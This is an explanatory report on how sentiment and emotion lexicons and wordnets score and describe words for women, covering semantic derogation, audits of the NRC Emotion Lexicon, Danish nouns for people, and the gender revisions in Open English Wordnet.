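# Sentiment lexicons and the unequal treatment of words for women in language technology: evidence and remedies

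## What a sentiment lexicon is, and what it means for words to treat women differently

A sentiment lexicon is a list of words that gives each word a label or a number for how positive or negative it is. The number usually stands for valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the word is. Programs use these lists for sentiment analysis, which is working out whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable view. The texts typically include customer reviews, newspaper editorials and social media posts. An emotion lexicon is similar but links words to emotions such as fear or joy, often with positive and negative labels as well.

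Since the 1970s, linguists have argued that English words for women tend to acquire negative and sexual meanings that the corresponding words for men do not. If they are right, a list of word scores could pass those associations on to any software that relies on it. Whether and how this happens depends on how people make the lists and how programs use them.

### How people and programs make the lists

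The oldest way to build a sentiment lexicon is to have people label words by hand. *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces this method to the General Inquirer, a 1966 text-analysis program with 1,915 positive and 2,291 negative words. The program doesn't grade words by strength, so "nice" counts for as much as "terrific".

Later lists score how positive or negative each word is, and many get these scores from crowds of paid raters. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built *VADER*, a lexicon for social media text, from more than 9,000 candidate words, emoticons and slang terms. Ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated each item out of context, from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The researchers averaged the ratings and kept an item only if its average differed from zero and the raters broadly agreed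 (a standard deviation below 2.5), which left just over 7,500 items. "Okay" has a score of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

Hutto and Gilbert asked raters to choose the score they thought "most other people" would choose. In pilot tests, this wording reduced disagreement and left the averages much the same. The score therefore estimates the common opinion of a word. This matters for words about people because, if most people look down on unmarried women, a carefully made list will record that.

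Some crowd-rated lists use best-worst scaling instead of numerical scales. A rater sees a few words at a time, usually four, and picks the most positive and the least positive. A word's score is the share of its appearances in which raters picked it as most positive minus the share in which they picked it as least positive. If a word appears in eight sets and is picked as most positive in three and least positive in one, its score is 3/8 − 1/8 = 0.25. The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance Lexicon has scores of this kind for 20,000 words. Besides valence, it has scores for arousal (how much energy a word suggests) and dominance (how much control).

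Human rating is slow, so some lists grow automatically from a handful of seed words, such as "good" and "lovely" at one end and "bad" and "horrible" at the other. A program scores every other word by its closeness to the two sets, and it needs some measure of closeness to do so. One source is a word embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word, computed from the contexts in which the word occurs. Words with similar surroundings get similar numbers. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin set out, the program averages the embeddings of the positive seeds (V⁺) and of the negative seeds (V⁻), subtracts one from the other, and measures how closely a word's embedding E(w) points in the resulting direction:

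score(w) = cos( E(w), V⁺ − V⁻ )

A word with a higher cosine is scored as more positive, and no rater has to check the score for "woman" or "wife". If a word for women appears often in hostile text, its score can fall even though no speaker would call the word itself unpleasant.

The other common source of closeness is a wordnet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms into synsets, each with a shared definition, and links them by relations such as "is a kind of". A program can pass a seed's label on to its synonyms and the opposite label to its antonyms. SentiWordNet, a lexicon built on the English WordNet, starts from the synsets of seven positive and seven negative words. A classifier learns from their definitions to sort other definitions into positive, negative and neutral, and a further step spreads the scores through the network. Because the scores belong to synsets, one word can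 have several scores. "Estimable" is 0.75 positive when it means deserving esteem and purely neutral when it means computable.

### How software scores a text

The simplest programs multiply the weight of each positive word by the number of times it occurs, add up the results, and do the same for negative words. If one total exceeds the other by a chosen ratio, the program labels the text positive or negative accordingly; otherwise it labels the text neutral. Other programs add or average signed scores. VADER, Hutto and Gilbert's system, also adjusts for grammar. An exclamation mark or "extremely" strengthens a score, "marginally" weakens it, and a negation shortly before a scored word reverses it. VADER's final scores range from −1 to 1, and it treats those between −0.05 and +0.05 as neutral.

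These adjustments account for grammar but don't correct a word's unfair starting score. This is because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, a word's affective meaning in lexicon-based models is generally fixed, regardless of context or the speaker's dialect or culture.

This invented example shows the effect on a matched pair, two words that differ only in the gender they denote. Suppose a lexicon scores only four words: "spinster" at −2, "bachelor" at 0, "contented" at +2 and "lonely" at −2.

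| Sentence (all scores invented) | Sum with "spinsters" | Sum with "bachelors" |
|---|---|---|
| The register lists forty ___ in the parish. | −2 | 0 |
| The register lists forty contented ___ in the parish. | 0 | +2 |
| The register lists forty lonely ___ in the parish. | −4 | −2 |

The top row is a neutral report, but a program with its cut-off at zero labels the version about women negative. Averaging over the eight words changes the score to −0.25, which is still negative. The version about women scores two points lower in every row, but the effect on the labels varies. With "lonely", both versions are negative, while with "contented", the version about men is positive and the one about women is neutral. The gap adds up in a long document, so a history of unmarried women that uses "spinster" fifty times gets −100 points from that word alone.

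How much this matters depends on how the lexicon is used. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish representational harms, where a system portrays a group in a discriminatory way, from allocational harms, where it distributes opportunities or resources unfairly. A researcher who used the invented lexicon to chart attitudes to unmarried women would cause representational harm, while a firm that ranked job applications by sentiment could cause allocational harm.

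### Schulz's claim of semantic derogation

The −2 is made up, but "spinster" is a stock example of semantic derogation, the process by which a word for a group acquires negative or sexual meanings over time. The linguist Muriel Schulz wrote about this process in "The Semantic Derogation of Woman" (1975). She argued that a word for a girl or woman may begin as neutral or even positive, become mildly disparaging, and end as a sexual insult. She wrote that virtually every originally neutral word for women had at some point taken on debased or obscene associations. *女性を表わす語の意味の悪化 (1)* (2014), a post on hellog, a Japanese blog about the history of English, lists ninety-nine of her examples, from "abbess" to "witch".

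Her case rests on pairs. Kochman-Haładyj (2007), in *Low Wenches and Slatternly Queans*, goes through many of them with dictionary evidence:

- "Master" kept its respectable senses. "Mistress", once a woman with authority over children, came to mean a woman who illicitly takes the place of a wife.
- "Spinster" originally meant a woman who worked at a spinning wheel, and at some point speakers also used it as a euphemism for a mistress or a prostitute. "Bachelor" did not go the same way.
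- "Courtier" still means someone at a royal court. "Courtesan" entered English in the fifteenth century with the same meaning and ended up meaning a prostitute.
- "Lord" remains a title for noblemen and deities, whereas any woman may call herself a "lady". Schulz called this loss of rank democratic levelling, and it need not involve any insult.

Schulz also found roughly a thousand words and phrases that describe women in sexually derogatory ways, and nothing near that number for men. In Farmer and Henley's slang dictionary she found over five hundred synonyms for "prostitute" and sixty-five for "whoremonger". The imbalance is large, but it is hard to turn into a rate because, according to Kochman-Haładyj, Schulz looked only at terms whose meaning had become more or less favourable, so there is no total for all words for women. The dictionary comparison is also looser than the one between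 "mistress" and "master", because a whoremonger is not the male counterpart of a prostitute.

To explain why these words took on worse meanings, Schulz drew on three causes that the semanticist Stephen Ullmann had proposed for worsening meanings in general, as Levshina, Koptjevskaja-Tamm and Östling summarise in *Revered and reviled*. The first is contamination, in which any word for a woman takes on a sexual suggestion because men tend to think of women in sexual terms. The second is euphemism. Speakers avoid naming prostitution directly and borrow a harmless word such as "laundress", but that word becomes tainted too and they need a new one. The third, and for Schulz the most important, is prejudice. She traced it to men's fear of women and ultimately, as hellog's *女性を表わす語の意味の悪化 (2)* (2014) recounts, to a fear of sexual inadequacy. Lakoff, in *Language and woman's place*, likewise took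 how people speak of women to reflect women's marginality and powerlessness.

The explanation based on men's fears is speculative, and word histories cannot really test it. The explanation based on euphemism assumes much less, only a taboo subject and a steady demand for words to cover it. A rival account assumes no ill will toward women. Sökefeld's *Höflichkeit von Personenbezeichnungen in historischen Wörterbüchern und die Pejorisierung von Frauenbezeichnungen* describes a dispute over German words for women. Keller argued that polite speakers used the higher-ranking words so freely that those words lost their rank. Nübling saw the same decline as a reflection of women's low standing in society.

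Words for men also acquire negative meanings, and "knave" is the usual example. Borkowska and Kleparski (2007), in *It Befalls Words to Fall Down*, trace it from Old English *cnafa*, "boy", through "boy servant" and "sly fellow" to "rogue". "Villain" once meant a farm worker, and "churl" simply a man. Low social status evidently worsens a word's meaning whichever sex it refers to. "Wench" also began as a word for a child, of either sex, and later meant a servant, but it came to imply unchastity, whereas "knave" came to imply dishonesty. Words for boys also had more ways to gain status. "Knight" once meant "boy", and "page" went from "boy" to the attendant of a person of rank. Borkowska and Kleparski conclude that improvements in meaning outnumber declines among words for men, and the reverse among words for women, though they also cite an older scholar, McKnight, who thought that the two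 processes balance across the vocabulary. Some words for women are exceptions, such as "bride", which never acquired a negative sexual sense. Kochman-Haładyj calls derogation a very strong tendency rather than a law without exceptions, which seems about right for evidence of this kind.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

Schulz wrote about the senses that words acquire. A complaint about a sentiment lexicon is usually about something else, and discussions of bias often run together at least four claims:

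- The word itself gets a lower rating. People who see "spinster" on its own give it a worse score than "bachelor".
- The word has extra senses that are sexual or negative, as "mistress" has and "master" has not.
- The word appears in worse or more bodily contexts. Its collocates, meaning the words that occur near it more often than chance would predict, are unflattering or concern the body.
- Software gives different scores to texts that contain the word.

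Any of these can be true without the others. "Girl" could once mean a prostitute, but in most contexts today it has no negative meaning, so a bad history does not guarantee a bad rating. A rater who sees "mistress" may think of a schoolteacher. If "spinster" is missing from a lexicon, a program that relies on that lexicon gives the word no weight, however much people dislike it. Contexts are especially easy to misjudge from a few examples. Levshina and colleagues object to an earlier argument that cited "hysterical" and "silly" as words that typically appear with "woman" and "girl", because another study of the same collection of British texts found "beautiful" and "glad" mostly with women and "cruel" and "ignorant" more often with men. They also analyzed sentences in English, Chinese and Russian and found no indication of significantly more negative sentiment toward women, although in some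 of their models words for women were less often neutral. These findings about context do not change Schulz's account of the history of "mistress".

The problems these claims describe can cause one another. An ugly extra sense can lower the ratings people give a word, and hostile contexts can lower the score a program derives from embeddings. Either way, the lower number enters the score of every text that contains the word. A swap test, which changes only the gendered words in a text and compares the software's outputs, detects this last effect. It would find the two-point gap in the invented register above, but not whether the gap came from raters, dictionary senses or the surrounding text. The remedy depends on the source, because correcting one entry by hand repairs a hand-made list but doesn't change an embedding.

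### Why a positive score can still be sexist

Favourable words can also put women at a disadvantage, so a lower score is not the only sign of trouble. In 1996 the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske argued that the classic definition of prejudice, as an antipathy based on a faulty generalisation, fits relations between women and men badly, because cultures have revered women as well as reviled them. They distinguished hostile sexism, which is openly negative, from benevolent sexism, which sounds favourable to women but confines them to stereotyped roles. Stańczak and Augenstein give the example of "attractive", a compliment that can still disadvantage women if it crowds out associations with words such as "professional". They also cite research in which benevolent sexism affected women's cognitive performance more strongly than hostile sexism did.

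Levshina and colleagues report that Williams and Best asked people in thirty countries whether they associated each of 300 adjectives more with women or with men, then scored the stereotypes for favourability, strength and activity. The male stereotype was stronger and more active in every country. The female stereotype was more favourable than the male one in several countries, including Peru, Italy and France, but less favourable in Nigeria, Japan and South Africa.

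A valence score measures only how favourable a word is. If one job reference calls a woman "warm and caring", another calls a man "brilliant and decisive", and every adjective scores +2, both references total +4 and a sentiment program scores them the same. Dominance scores might capture some of the difference. But showing whether writers use "brilliant" more often for men than for women requires counting the words they use for each.

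## The NRC Emotion Lexicon and its correction

The NRC Emotion Lexicon, from the National Research Council of Canada, is one of the most widely used emotion lexicons. It labels about 14,000 English words as positive, negative or neither, and links them to eight emotions: anger, fear, anticipation, trust, surprise, sadness, joy and disgust. Its makers, Saif Mohammad and Peter Turney, also offer machine translations into 108 languages. The lexicon's home page, *NRC Emotion Lexicon* (Mohammad and Turney, 2011), lists uses in psychology, public health, the study of novels, and research comparing attitudes towards men and women at work. A faulty label on a word for women can therefore affect a lot of research.

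### How Mohammad and Turney collected the labels

*Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon* (Mohammad and Turney, 2013) describes the method for a first batch of 10,170 word senses. Mohammad and Turney took frequent words and two-word phrases from the Macquarie Thesaurus and added words from the General Inquirer and from WordNet Affect, a small list of emotion words built on WordNet. They treated a word's thesaurus categories as its senses, so a word in two categories counted as two items to rate. For the released version, they switched to the 1911 edition of Roget's Thesaurus because, as *Tracking Sentiment in Mail* (2013) explains, it is in the public domain and they could distribute the results freely.

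The researchers requested five workers on Mechanical Turk for each item and paid four cents per answer sheet. The first question tested whether workers knew the word's meaning. For "startle", they had to pick the closest word from "automobile", "shake", "honesty" and "entertain". The right answer steered them to the intended sense, and a random guess would be wrong three times out of four. If a worker got it wrong, the researchers discarded all their answers for that item. The remaining questions asked how positive the word was, how negative, and how strongly people associate it with each of the eight emotions, with four possible answers from "not" to "strongly".

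Mohammad and Turney tested the word "associated" before choosing it. In a pilot with about 2,100 terms, they asked some workers which emotions a word "evokes" and others which it is "associated" with. All five workers agreed 61% of the time when the question used "associated" and 56% when it used "evokes". The researchers suspect that "evokes" makes people think of their own experience, while "associated" makes them think of what others widely accept. If so, the labels lean towards common opinion, as VADER's scores do.

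Each yes-or-no label in the lexicon is the majority answer after counting "not" and "weakly" as no and "moderately" and "strongly" as yes. An item needed at least three valid answer sheets to stay in the lexicon, so two people could decide a word's label, although the average was 4.4 sheets. About 300 workers supplied more than 33,000 of the 38,726 valid sheets.

The workers' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.62 for negative and 0.45 for positive, but averaged only 0.29 for the emotions (0.31 for disgust, 0.39 for sadness). Mohammad and Turney point out that kappa can understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, and most words here had no emotion. Even so, a single disgust label is weak evidence of what English speakers associate with a word.

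Finally, they merged about 24,200 word senses into about 14,200 words, which discarded the distinction between senses that the opening question had drawn. If workers had rated "mistress" once as a teacher and once as a lover, both sets of ratings would have ended up in the same entry.

### The faulty labels

In *Hell Hath No Fury?*, Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson (2021) went through the lexicon and found many labels they considered wrong or insulting. The lexicon labels "lesbian" and "fat" with disgust and sadness, "mosque" with anger, and "blackness" with fear and sadness. It also has many odd labels that have nothing to do with people, such as anger for "stone" and six of the eight emotions for "tree".

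They describe three kinds of problem and give rough estimates, not counts, for each:

- **No part of speech.** "Console" has sadness, which suits the verb but not the small table. They guess that this affects about a third of the words with emotion labels.
- **Labels that fit only some contexts.** "Fire" has fear, and "abundance" has disgust, joy, trust and anticipation. They put these at 600 entries or more.
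- **Simple errors and biases.** No ordinary use of the word supports the label. They count "lesbian" here and estimate a few hundred such entries.

Zad and colleagues partly blame the questionnaire. Asking how strongly a word is associated with disgust invites people to look for a connection, and because the word is shown without a sentence, they have to imagine one. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by collecting new ratings with different wording.

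Their title comes from the saying about the fury of "a woman scorned". They write that it is as if the raters had read that line and labelled "woman" with anger. This is an analogy, and "woman" does not appear in their lists of faulty labels. The only terms for women among their examples are "lesbian" and "aunt", which is labelled with trust. They also list "monk", again with trust, but don't give the labels for "uncle" or "nun". Their audit therefore shows that the lexicon contains a pejorative label for a group of women, but not that terms for women fare worse than terms for men.

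### The correction, step by step

Zad and colleagues set aside the 9,719 words with no emotion label, which left 4,463. They then worked in three steps:

1. **Part of speech.** They looked up each word in WordNet as a noun, verb, adjective and adverb, and made a separate entry for each part of speech they found. This produced 6,166 entries.
2. **Comparison with another lexicon.** A program checked each entry against WordNet Affect. It marked the entry "presumed emotional" if the word had an emotion label there, if a synonym of its first WordNet sense had one, or if the definition of that sense contained an emotional word. This was true of 2,328 entries. The other 3,838 became "unknown".
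3. **Manual review.** Two of the researchers checked all 6,166 entries against WordNet and against examples of the words in use. They kept at least one emotion label on 1,957 of the "presumed emotional" entries and 1,729 of the "unknown" ones, and made the remaining 2,480 neutral.

The 2,480 neutral entries are 40% of the total, but this isn't the original lexicon's error rate. Some of those entries existed only because the researchers had split words by part of speech, as with "console" the table. The figure also leaves out entries that changed from one emotion label to another, such as "bully" as an adjective meaning "very good", which went from anger and fear to surprise and joy. The list they released is slightly shorter than the one in their paper, with 5,916 entries according to a registry of language resources, ISLRN's *NRC Emotion Lexicon* (2021).

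They tested the result with an existing program that detects emotions in sentences. The test sentences came from fairy tales by Beatrix Potter, the Brothers Grimm and Hans Christian Andersen, and covered six of the eight emotions. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of the program's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. A perfect score is 1. The score rose from 0.435 with the list from step 1 to 0.460 with the list from step 2 and 0.484 with the final list.

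That is a modest improvement. The correction to "lesbian" probably contributed little to it, because "stone" and "tree" must be far more common in fairy tales. Zad and colleagues did not test whether the corrected lexicon treats texts about women and men more equally.

### Matched pairs in the main lexicons

Researchers could test the claim about words for women directly by looking up many matched pairs, such as "widow" and "widower", in all the main lexicons and comparing their scores. No one seems to have published such a systematic audit for the NRC lexicons, VADER, AFINN or the norms that Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert published in 2013. The general claim that sentiment lexicons give terms for women worse scores therefore rests on scattered entries such as "lesbian".

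Nielsen (2011) scored the words in *AFINN* by himself, from −5 to +5. A longer version of the list, with 3,382 entries, leaves out "boy", "girl", "actor" and "actress", so none of these words affects a text's score. "Bitch" and "bastard" both have −5, and "beautiful" and "handsome" both have +3. But "hero" has +2 while "heroine" is missing, and "god" has +1 while "goddess" is missing. A film review therefore gains two points for calling a man a hero but none for calling a woman a heroine. This disadvantages women without any negative score, and an audit that looked only at pairs in which both words have scores would miss it.

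An audit would also need to allow for the different questions behind the scores:

| Lexicon | English entries | Raters | What the raters judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC Emotion Lexicon | about 14,200 | five requested per word sense | how positive or negative the word is, and its association with each emotion |
| NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance Lexicon, 2018 entries | about 20,000 | crowd workers | which word in a small set is most positive and which is least |
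| The same lexicon, entries added in 2025 | about 35,000 | nine requested per term | how positive or negative the word's associations are, from −3 to 3 |
| VADER | about 7,500 | ten per word | how positive or negative the word is, from −4 to +4 |
| AFINN | 2,477 | Nielsen alone | how positive or negative the word is, from −5 to +5 |
| Warriner norms | about 14,000 | 419 people in all for valence | how happy or unhappy they felt on reading the word, from 1 to 9 |

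The instructions for the Warriner norms, which appear in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024), ask for the rater's own feelings, whereas VADER's asked for the common opinion. Someone who likes the word "spinster" but expects others to dislike it would rate it positively in the Warriner study and negatively in VADER.

For the 2025 entries in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, Mohammad (2025) told raters to count "superiority" as positive and "inferiority" and "insignificance" as negative. A word for a low-status group could therefore get a low valence score even if nobody found it unpleasant. The low end of the dominance scale included "weak", "cared-for" and "guided", which is close to the stereotype behind benevolent sexism.

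Mohammad also added the new ratings to the 2018 ones without having the older words rated again. If one word in a pair has a 2018 rating and the other has a 2025 rating, part of any gap between them could come from the change of method.

High reliability doesn't rule out prejudice either. When Mohammad repeatedly split the valence ratings for each word into two halves and compared the resulting scores, the correlation was 0.99, so another group of similar raters would give much the same scores and show the same prejudices. Low scores for words for women would not necessarily reflect only men's opinions, because women made up about 53% of the 2025 raters who stated their gender and 60% of the Warriner raters.

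Men and women may still rate some words differently, which a single average rating doesn't show. Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, found statistically significant differences between demographic groups in the original ratings, and Mohammad (2019), in *Norms of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance for 20,000 Words*, reports that ratings differ by gender, age and personality.

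### Whether to correct the entries or keep them

Mohammad (2022) argues in *Best Practices in the Creation and Use of Emotion Lexicons* that lexicons record how people perceive words, not the truth about them. He acknowledges that some entries contain "inappropriate" biases, such as low valence scores for certain demographic groups. He says these entries can be useful to researchers who study prejudice, because they document it, but that anyone using the lexicon for another task should remove them where necessary.

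Zad and colleagues argue that software applies a general-purpose lexicon's labels to every text, so a label should hold in most contexts, and disgust does not belong to most uses of "lesbian". Mohammad would also keep that label out of a program that scores social media posts. The main difference is that Zad and colleagues changed the shared list, whereas Mohammad leaves much of that work to each user, although he also wants lexicon makers to fix errors and issue warnings.

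If checking is left to users, many won't do it. But the correction also has a weakness, because it replaces a crowd's judgement with that of two researchers. Their agreement was very high (kappa = 0.928), but they had worked out their rules together over several pilot rounds. A historian of prejudice who had only the corrected list would also lose evidence.

The argument for keeping the labels as a record is also weaker for this lexicon than for one with many ratings per word, because a few workers who often disagreed about disgust cannot establish how English speakers feel about lesbians. Mohammad recommends publishing the individual ratings as well as the combined ones. This seems the best approach, since researchers could study the raw answers, including how many people gave them, while software used a corrected list.

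His advice to users includes several practical steps:

- Look up the most frequent words in the texts and remove entries that don't suit them, whether because of the wrong sense or because of prejudice.
- Consider dropping words with several common meanings.
- Don't use a general lexicon to generate text without first dealing with its biases.
- Base conclusions on many texts, ideally at least 100 for each score, and compare the results with those for another period or group.
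- Describe the results as changes in the use of emotion words, not as changes in what people feel.

Checking the frequent words is the step most likely to catch a bad score for "spinster". Using more texts helps with random errors, which tend to cancel out, but it won't reduce the error from "spinster" if every text about unmarried women contains the word. Comparing two sets of texts works well when a faulty entry affects both equally, as "stone" might in news from two different years, but it fails when one set is about women and the other is about men, because the gendered words differ between them.

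### How much the choice of lexicon changes the conclusions

Czarnek and Stillwell (2022) show in *Two is better than one* that a small group of words can change the answer to a research question. To test whether people express more positive feeling as they age, they scored nearly 5 million tweets by 3,573 people aged 18 to 78, once with the NRC Emotion Lexicon and once with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a commercial program whose word lists come from expert judges.

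With both lexicons, positive language increased until about age 50. After that, it fell sharply according to LIWC but kept rising until 65 according to the NRC lexicon. A psychologist using LIWC would have rejected a well-known theory of ageing, while one using the NRC lexicon would have supported it.

Czarnek and Stillwell traced most of the gap to politics. Older people tweeted more about it, and the NRC lexicon labels words such as "president", "vote" and "democracy" as positive. When they removed 187 positive and 22 negative words from the lexicon, the two curves for positive language became similar. Some of this was inevitable, because they had chosen words whose use conflicted with the LIWC scores. The curves for negative language still differed in whether the youngest or the oldest people used the most.

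Czarnek and Stillwell did not compare texts about women with texts about men, so the size of any such effect is unknown. But one could arise because words for women are common in texts about women, just as political words were common in older people's tweets, and lexicons differ in which words for women they include and how they label them. Czarnek and Stillwell also found 81 words that the NRC lexicon labels both positive and negative, including "midwife". A program that subtracts negative words from positive ones would count "midwife" as zero, while one that reports only negative words would count every mention as negative.

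Czarnek and Stillwell recommend using at least two lexicons and, if the results differ, finding out which words are responsible. This helps catch the quirks of a single lexicon, but is less useful against a prejudice that most people share, because all the lexicons will contain it.

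## How wordnets and dictionaries describe women, and how some were revised

Lexicon makers often take words, definitions or labels from a wordnet or dictionary, so a one-sided description of women there can also affect the lexicon's scores. Braasch and Pedersen (2010), in *Encoding Attitude and Connotation in wordnets*, examined 650 nouns for people with positive or negative connotations in DanNet, the Danish wordnet. Most were negative. The most important feature was attractive appearance among the nouns for women, and disapproval of conduct and manners among those for men. These Danish nouns therefore do not fit the simple claim that words for women are more negative.

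### What Danish nouns praise and condemn

Pedersen and Braasch explain in *What do we need to know about humans* that DanNet's coders relied on an ordinary dictionary, Den Danske Ordbog (the Danish Dictionary), using its definitions, example sentences and labels, such as "nedsættende" (derogatory). "Pige" (girl) is coded as neutral, "sild" (chick) as positive and "tøjte" (tart) as negative. All three can mean a young woman, but they belong to separate synsets because their connotations differ. The coders also recorded which feature of the person each judgement concerns.

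An earlier and smaller count, from 2009, shows the detail:

| Feature judged | Nouns for women: negative | positive | Nouns for men: negative | positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour | 10 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Temper, mind and manners | 15 | 0 | 14 | 3 |
| Appearance | 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Body shape | 3 | 2 | not listed | not listed |
| Physical power | not listed | not listed | 1 | 2 |
| Intellect and ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
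| General | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 20 | 37 | 10 |

About 66% of the nouns for women are negative, compared with 79% of those for men (Pedersen and Braasch print 81%, but their own counts give 79%). Nouns that can refer to either sex are also 79% negative. With so few words, the gap between women and men could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14 in a simple test). The figures therefore don't show that Danish treats women better, but they also don't support the idea that its nouns for women are more negative. Even the number of negative nouns about sexual behaviour is the same for both sexes.

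Half of the positive nouns for women concern looks or figure, compared with two of the ten for men. Only one in ten praises intellect or ability, for women and men alike. A program that averaged the positive and negative labels would rate the nouns for women more favourably, but it would not detect the difference in what they praise. It would also miss the difference between "warm" and "brilliant" in a job reference, because both words are positive.

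The ranking of features is less stable than the overall pattern. In the 2009 count, sexual behaviour came first for women, one noun ahead of temper and manners, and appearance came third. Once the coders had reached 650 nouns, appearance was the most important feature. Pedersen and Braasch also concluded that women have more connotations than men, because they found 58 nouns with connotations for women and 47 for men. To support that, they would need the total number of nouns for each sex, including the neutral ones.

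### A Danish sentiment lexicon without the section on women

The Danish Dictionary is also the basis of the Danish Sentiment Lexicon, which gives 13,859 words a value from −3 to +3. In *A Thesaurus-Based Sentiment Lexicon for Danish*, Nimb, Olsen and colleagues (2022) started from a thesaurus that sorts the dictionary's vocabulary into 888 sections. Two lexicographers picked about a quarter of the sections, those whose titles suggested positive or negative words, such as "Sadness" and "Friendship". They then judged about 25,000 word senses, comparing each with its near-synonyms. In the finished lexicon, 62% of the words are negative.

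The lexicographers did not select the sections "Woman" and "Man". They later added 168 words that the dictionary labels derogatory and that the chosen sections lacked, but they acknowledge that some negative synonyms of such words may still be missing. They also dropped words that have a common neutral sense alongside a negative one, such as "gås", which means "goose" but also "stupid woman".

Leaving such words out keeps neutral texts about women from being wrongly scored as negative, but it also means that insults to women are not counted. Nimb and colleagues did not compare the values of words for women with those of words for men, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

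Even when an insult is in the lexicon, its score gives little information about what kind of insult it is. In *Fra ‘sandheden om sproget’ til et opgør med stereotyper*, Nimb (2024) notes that "miljøsvin", someone who harms the environment, shares the lowest value with a slur for immigrants. She would add separate information about how offensive each word is.

### "Slovenly woman" and "rich man" in Princeton WordNet

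Princeton WordNet, the original English wordnet, has more obvious problems. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Disagreeable, Slovenly, Honest and Un-named Women*, extracted its entries for people and sorted them by sex, using the words in their definitions. They then checked which of the 572 entries ending in "-man", "-woman" or "-person" had counterparts.

Three entries had a version for women and a neutral version but none for men: "disagreeable woman", "unpleasant woman" and "slovenly woman". Two had a version for men and a neutral version but none for women: "rich man" and "wealthy man". Eleven more existed only for women, among them "kept woman", "loose woman" and "honest woman". WordNet defined "honest woman" as a wife who has married a man she had been living with, "especially if she is pregnant at the time".

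Zhu and colleagues measured the difference by running VADER on the definitions. The 14 entries for women that had no male counterpart had an average score of −0.141, while the 52 entries for men that had no female counterpart averaged 0.056. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.035).

This is one of the few direct measurements of sentiment in a wordnet, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. "Disagreeable woman" and "unpleasant woman" have the same definition, as do "charwoman" and "cleaning woman", so the test counted two definitions twice. A low score can also reflect misfortune instead of contempt. The definition of "widow woman" mentions a dead husband, and that of "comfort woman" describes women whom the Japanese military forced into prostitution. Most importantly, Zhu and colleagues chose these entries because they had no counterpart, so the result does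 not apply to matched pairs such as "policeman" and "policewoman", or to "wife" and "spinster", which have none of the three endings.

WordNet's entries were not consistently harsher on women either. It defined "slovenly person" as "a coarse obnoxious person" and "slovenly woman" as "a dirty untidy woman". "Dirty old man" was among the entries for men only. But WordNet had no entry for "slovenly man", which makes untidiness look like a fault worth naming specifically in women.

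Other differences were unrelated to sentiment. Of 382 entries ending in "-man", 303 had a definition that could apply to anyone. "Policeman", for example, was defined as a member of a police force. Sixty-two entries had versions for both sexes, and in ten of these the man's definition was detailed while the woman's only pointed to another entry. "Horseman" was "a man skilled in equitation", and "horsewoman" was "a woman horseman".

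### How Open English Wordnet changed its entries

Princeton WordNet is no longer regularly maintained. Open English Wordnet is a version that volunteers and researchers keep up to date, and its files can replace the original in existing software. Several of the researchers who had examined the Princeton version joined its maintainers to revise it, and McCrae, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Remedying Gender Bias in Open English Wordnet*, describe what changed in the 2024 release. They distinguish five types of bias:

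- Explicit marking of sex: a word such as "policeman" has a gendered ending but a neutral definition.
- Generic "he": a definition uses "he" or "himself" for a person of either sex, as in a researcher "who devotes himself to doing research".
- Contextual bias: entries tie a trait or role to one sex, as with "slovenly woman" and "rich man".
- Distributional bias: one sex appears far more often, for example among the names of famous people.
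- Definitional bias: one sex gets fuller definitions, as with "horseman" and "horsewoman".

Most of the work went into the first type. The team collected gendered words from a list in Wiktionary and then searched for typical endings. The endings also caught words such as "German", so they checked the results by hand and kept 556 of 1,092. They then made four kinds of structural change:

| Problem | Example | Change | New synsets |
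|---|---|---|---|
| A gendered word had no link to its gender | "Actress" was a kind of "actor" and nothing else | They added a second link, to "woman" | 0 |
| A word for one sex shared a synset with the neutral word | "Policewoman" was a kind of "police officer", which had "policeman" as a synonym | They gave "policeman" its own synset, as a kind of man | 31 |
| The neutral word needed separate words for both sexes | "Graduate", "alumnus" and "alumna" shared one synset | They gave "alumnus" and "alumna" a synset each | 226 |
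| Only one sex had a word | "Trophy wife" had no male counterpart | They added "trophy husband", as a kind of husband | 60 |

That makes 317 new synsets. The team also changed the definitions or links of more than 400 others.

The second change matters for software because many programs use a wordnet to decide which sense a word has in a text. In the old structure, a program that recognised a female police officer had to assign her to a synset that also contained "policeman". Now it can assign her to a neutral synset or one for women. The new links also make it easier to find matched pairs. Princeton WordNet marked the sex of only 248 words for roles, whereas the 2024 release marks 1,186 synsets. These would be a useful starting point for the missing audit of sentiment lexicons.

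Before adding a male or female counterpart for a word, the researchers looked for evidence in other dictionaries and in large text collections that the counterpart was in use. They found none for a female version of "hodman" (a labourer who carries bricks), so they did not add one. They objected to adding "slovenly man" to match "slovenly woman" because it would have extended a prejudice about women to men. They decided to remove most phrases of this kind, since a reader or a program can work out the meaning from the separate words.

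The extent of this removal is not entirely clear, because McCrae and colleagues also state that the changes removed no synsets. Both statements can be true if the researchers deleted a phrase from a synset that still contained other words. In that case, a definition such as "a dirty untidy woman" would still be there for the remaining synonyms.

### Pronouns and definition lengths

To study generic "he", McCrae and colleagues classified every gendered pronoun in the definitions of the 2023 release. They found 1,069 male pronouns and 164 female ones. Most referred to someone whose sex was clear, but 181 male pronouns and 2 female ones stood for a person of either sex. These two female pronouns both followed a stereotype, as one was in the definition of "shopper" and the other was in a definition of the verb "shepherd" that mentions a teacher.

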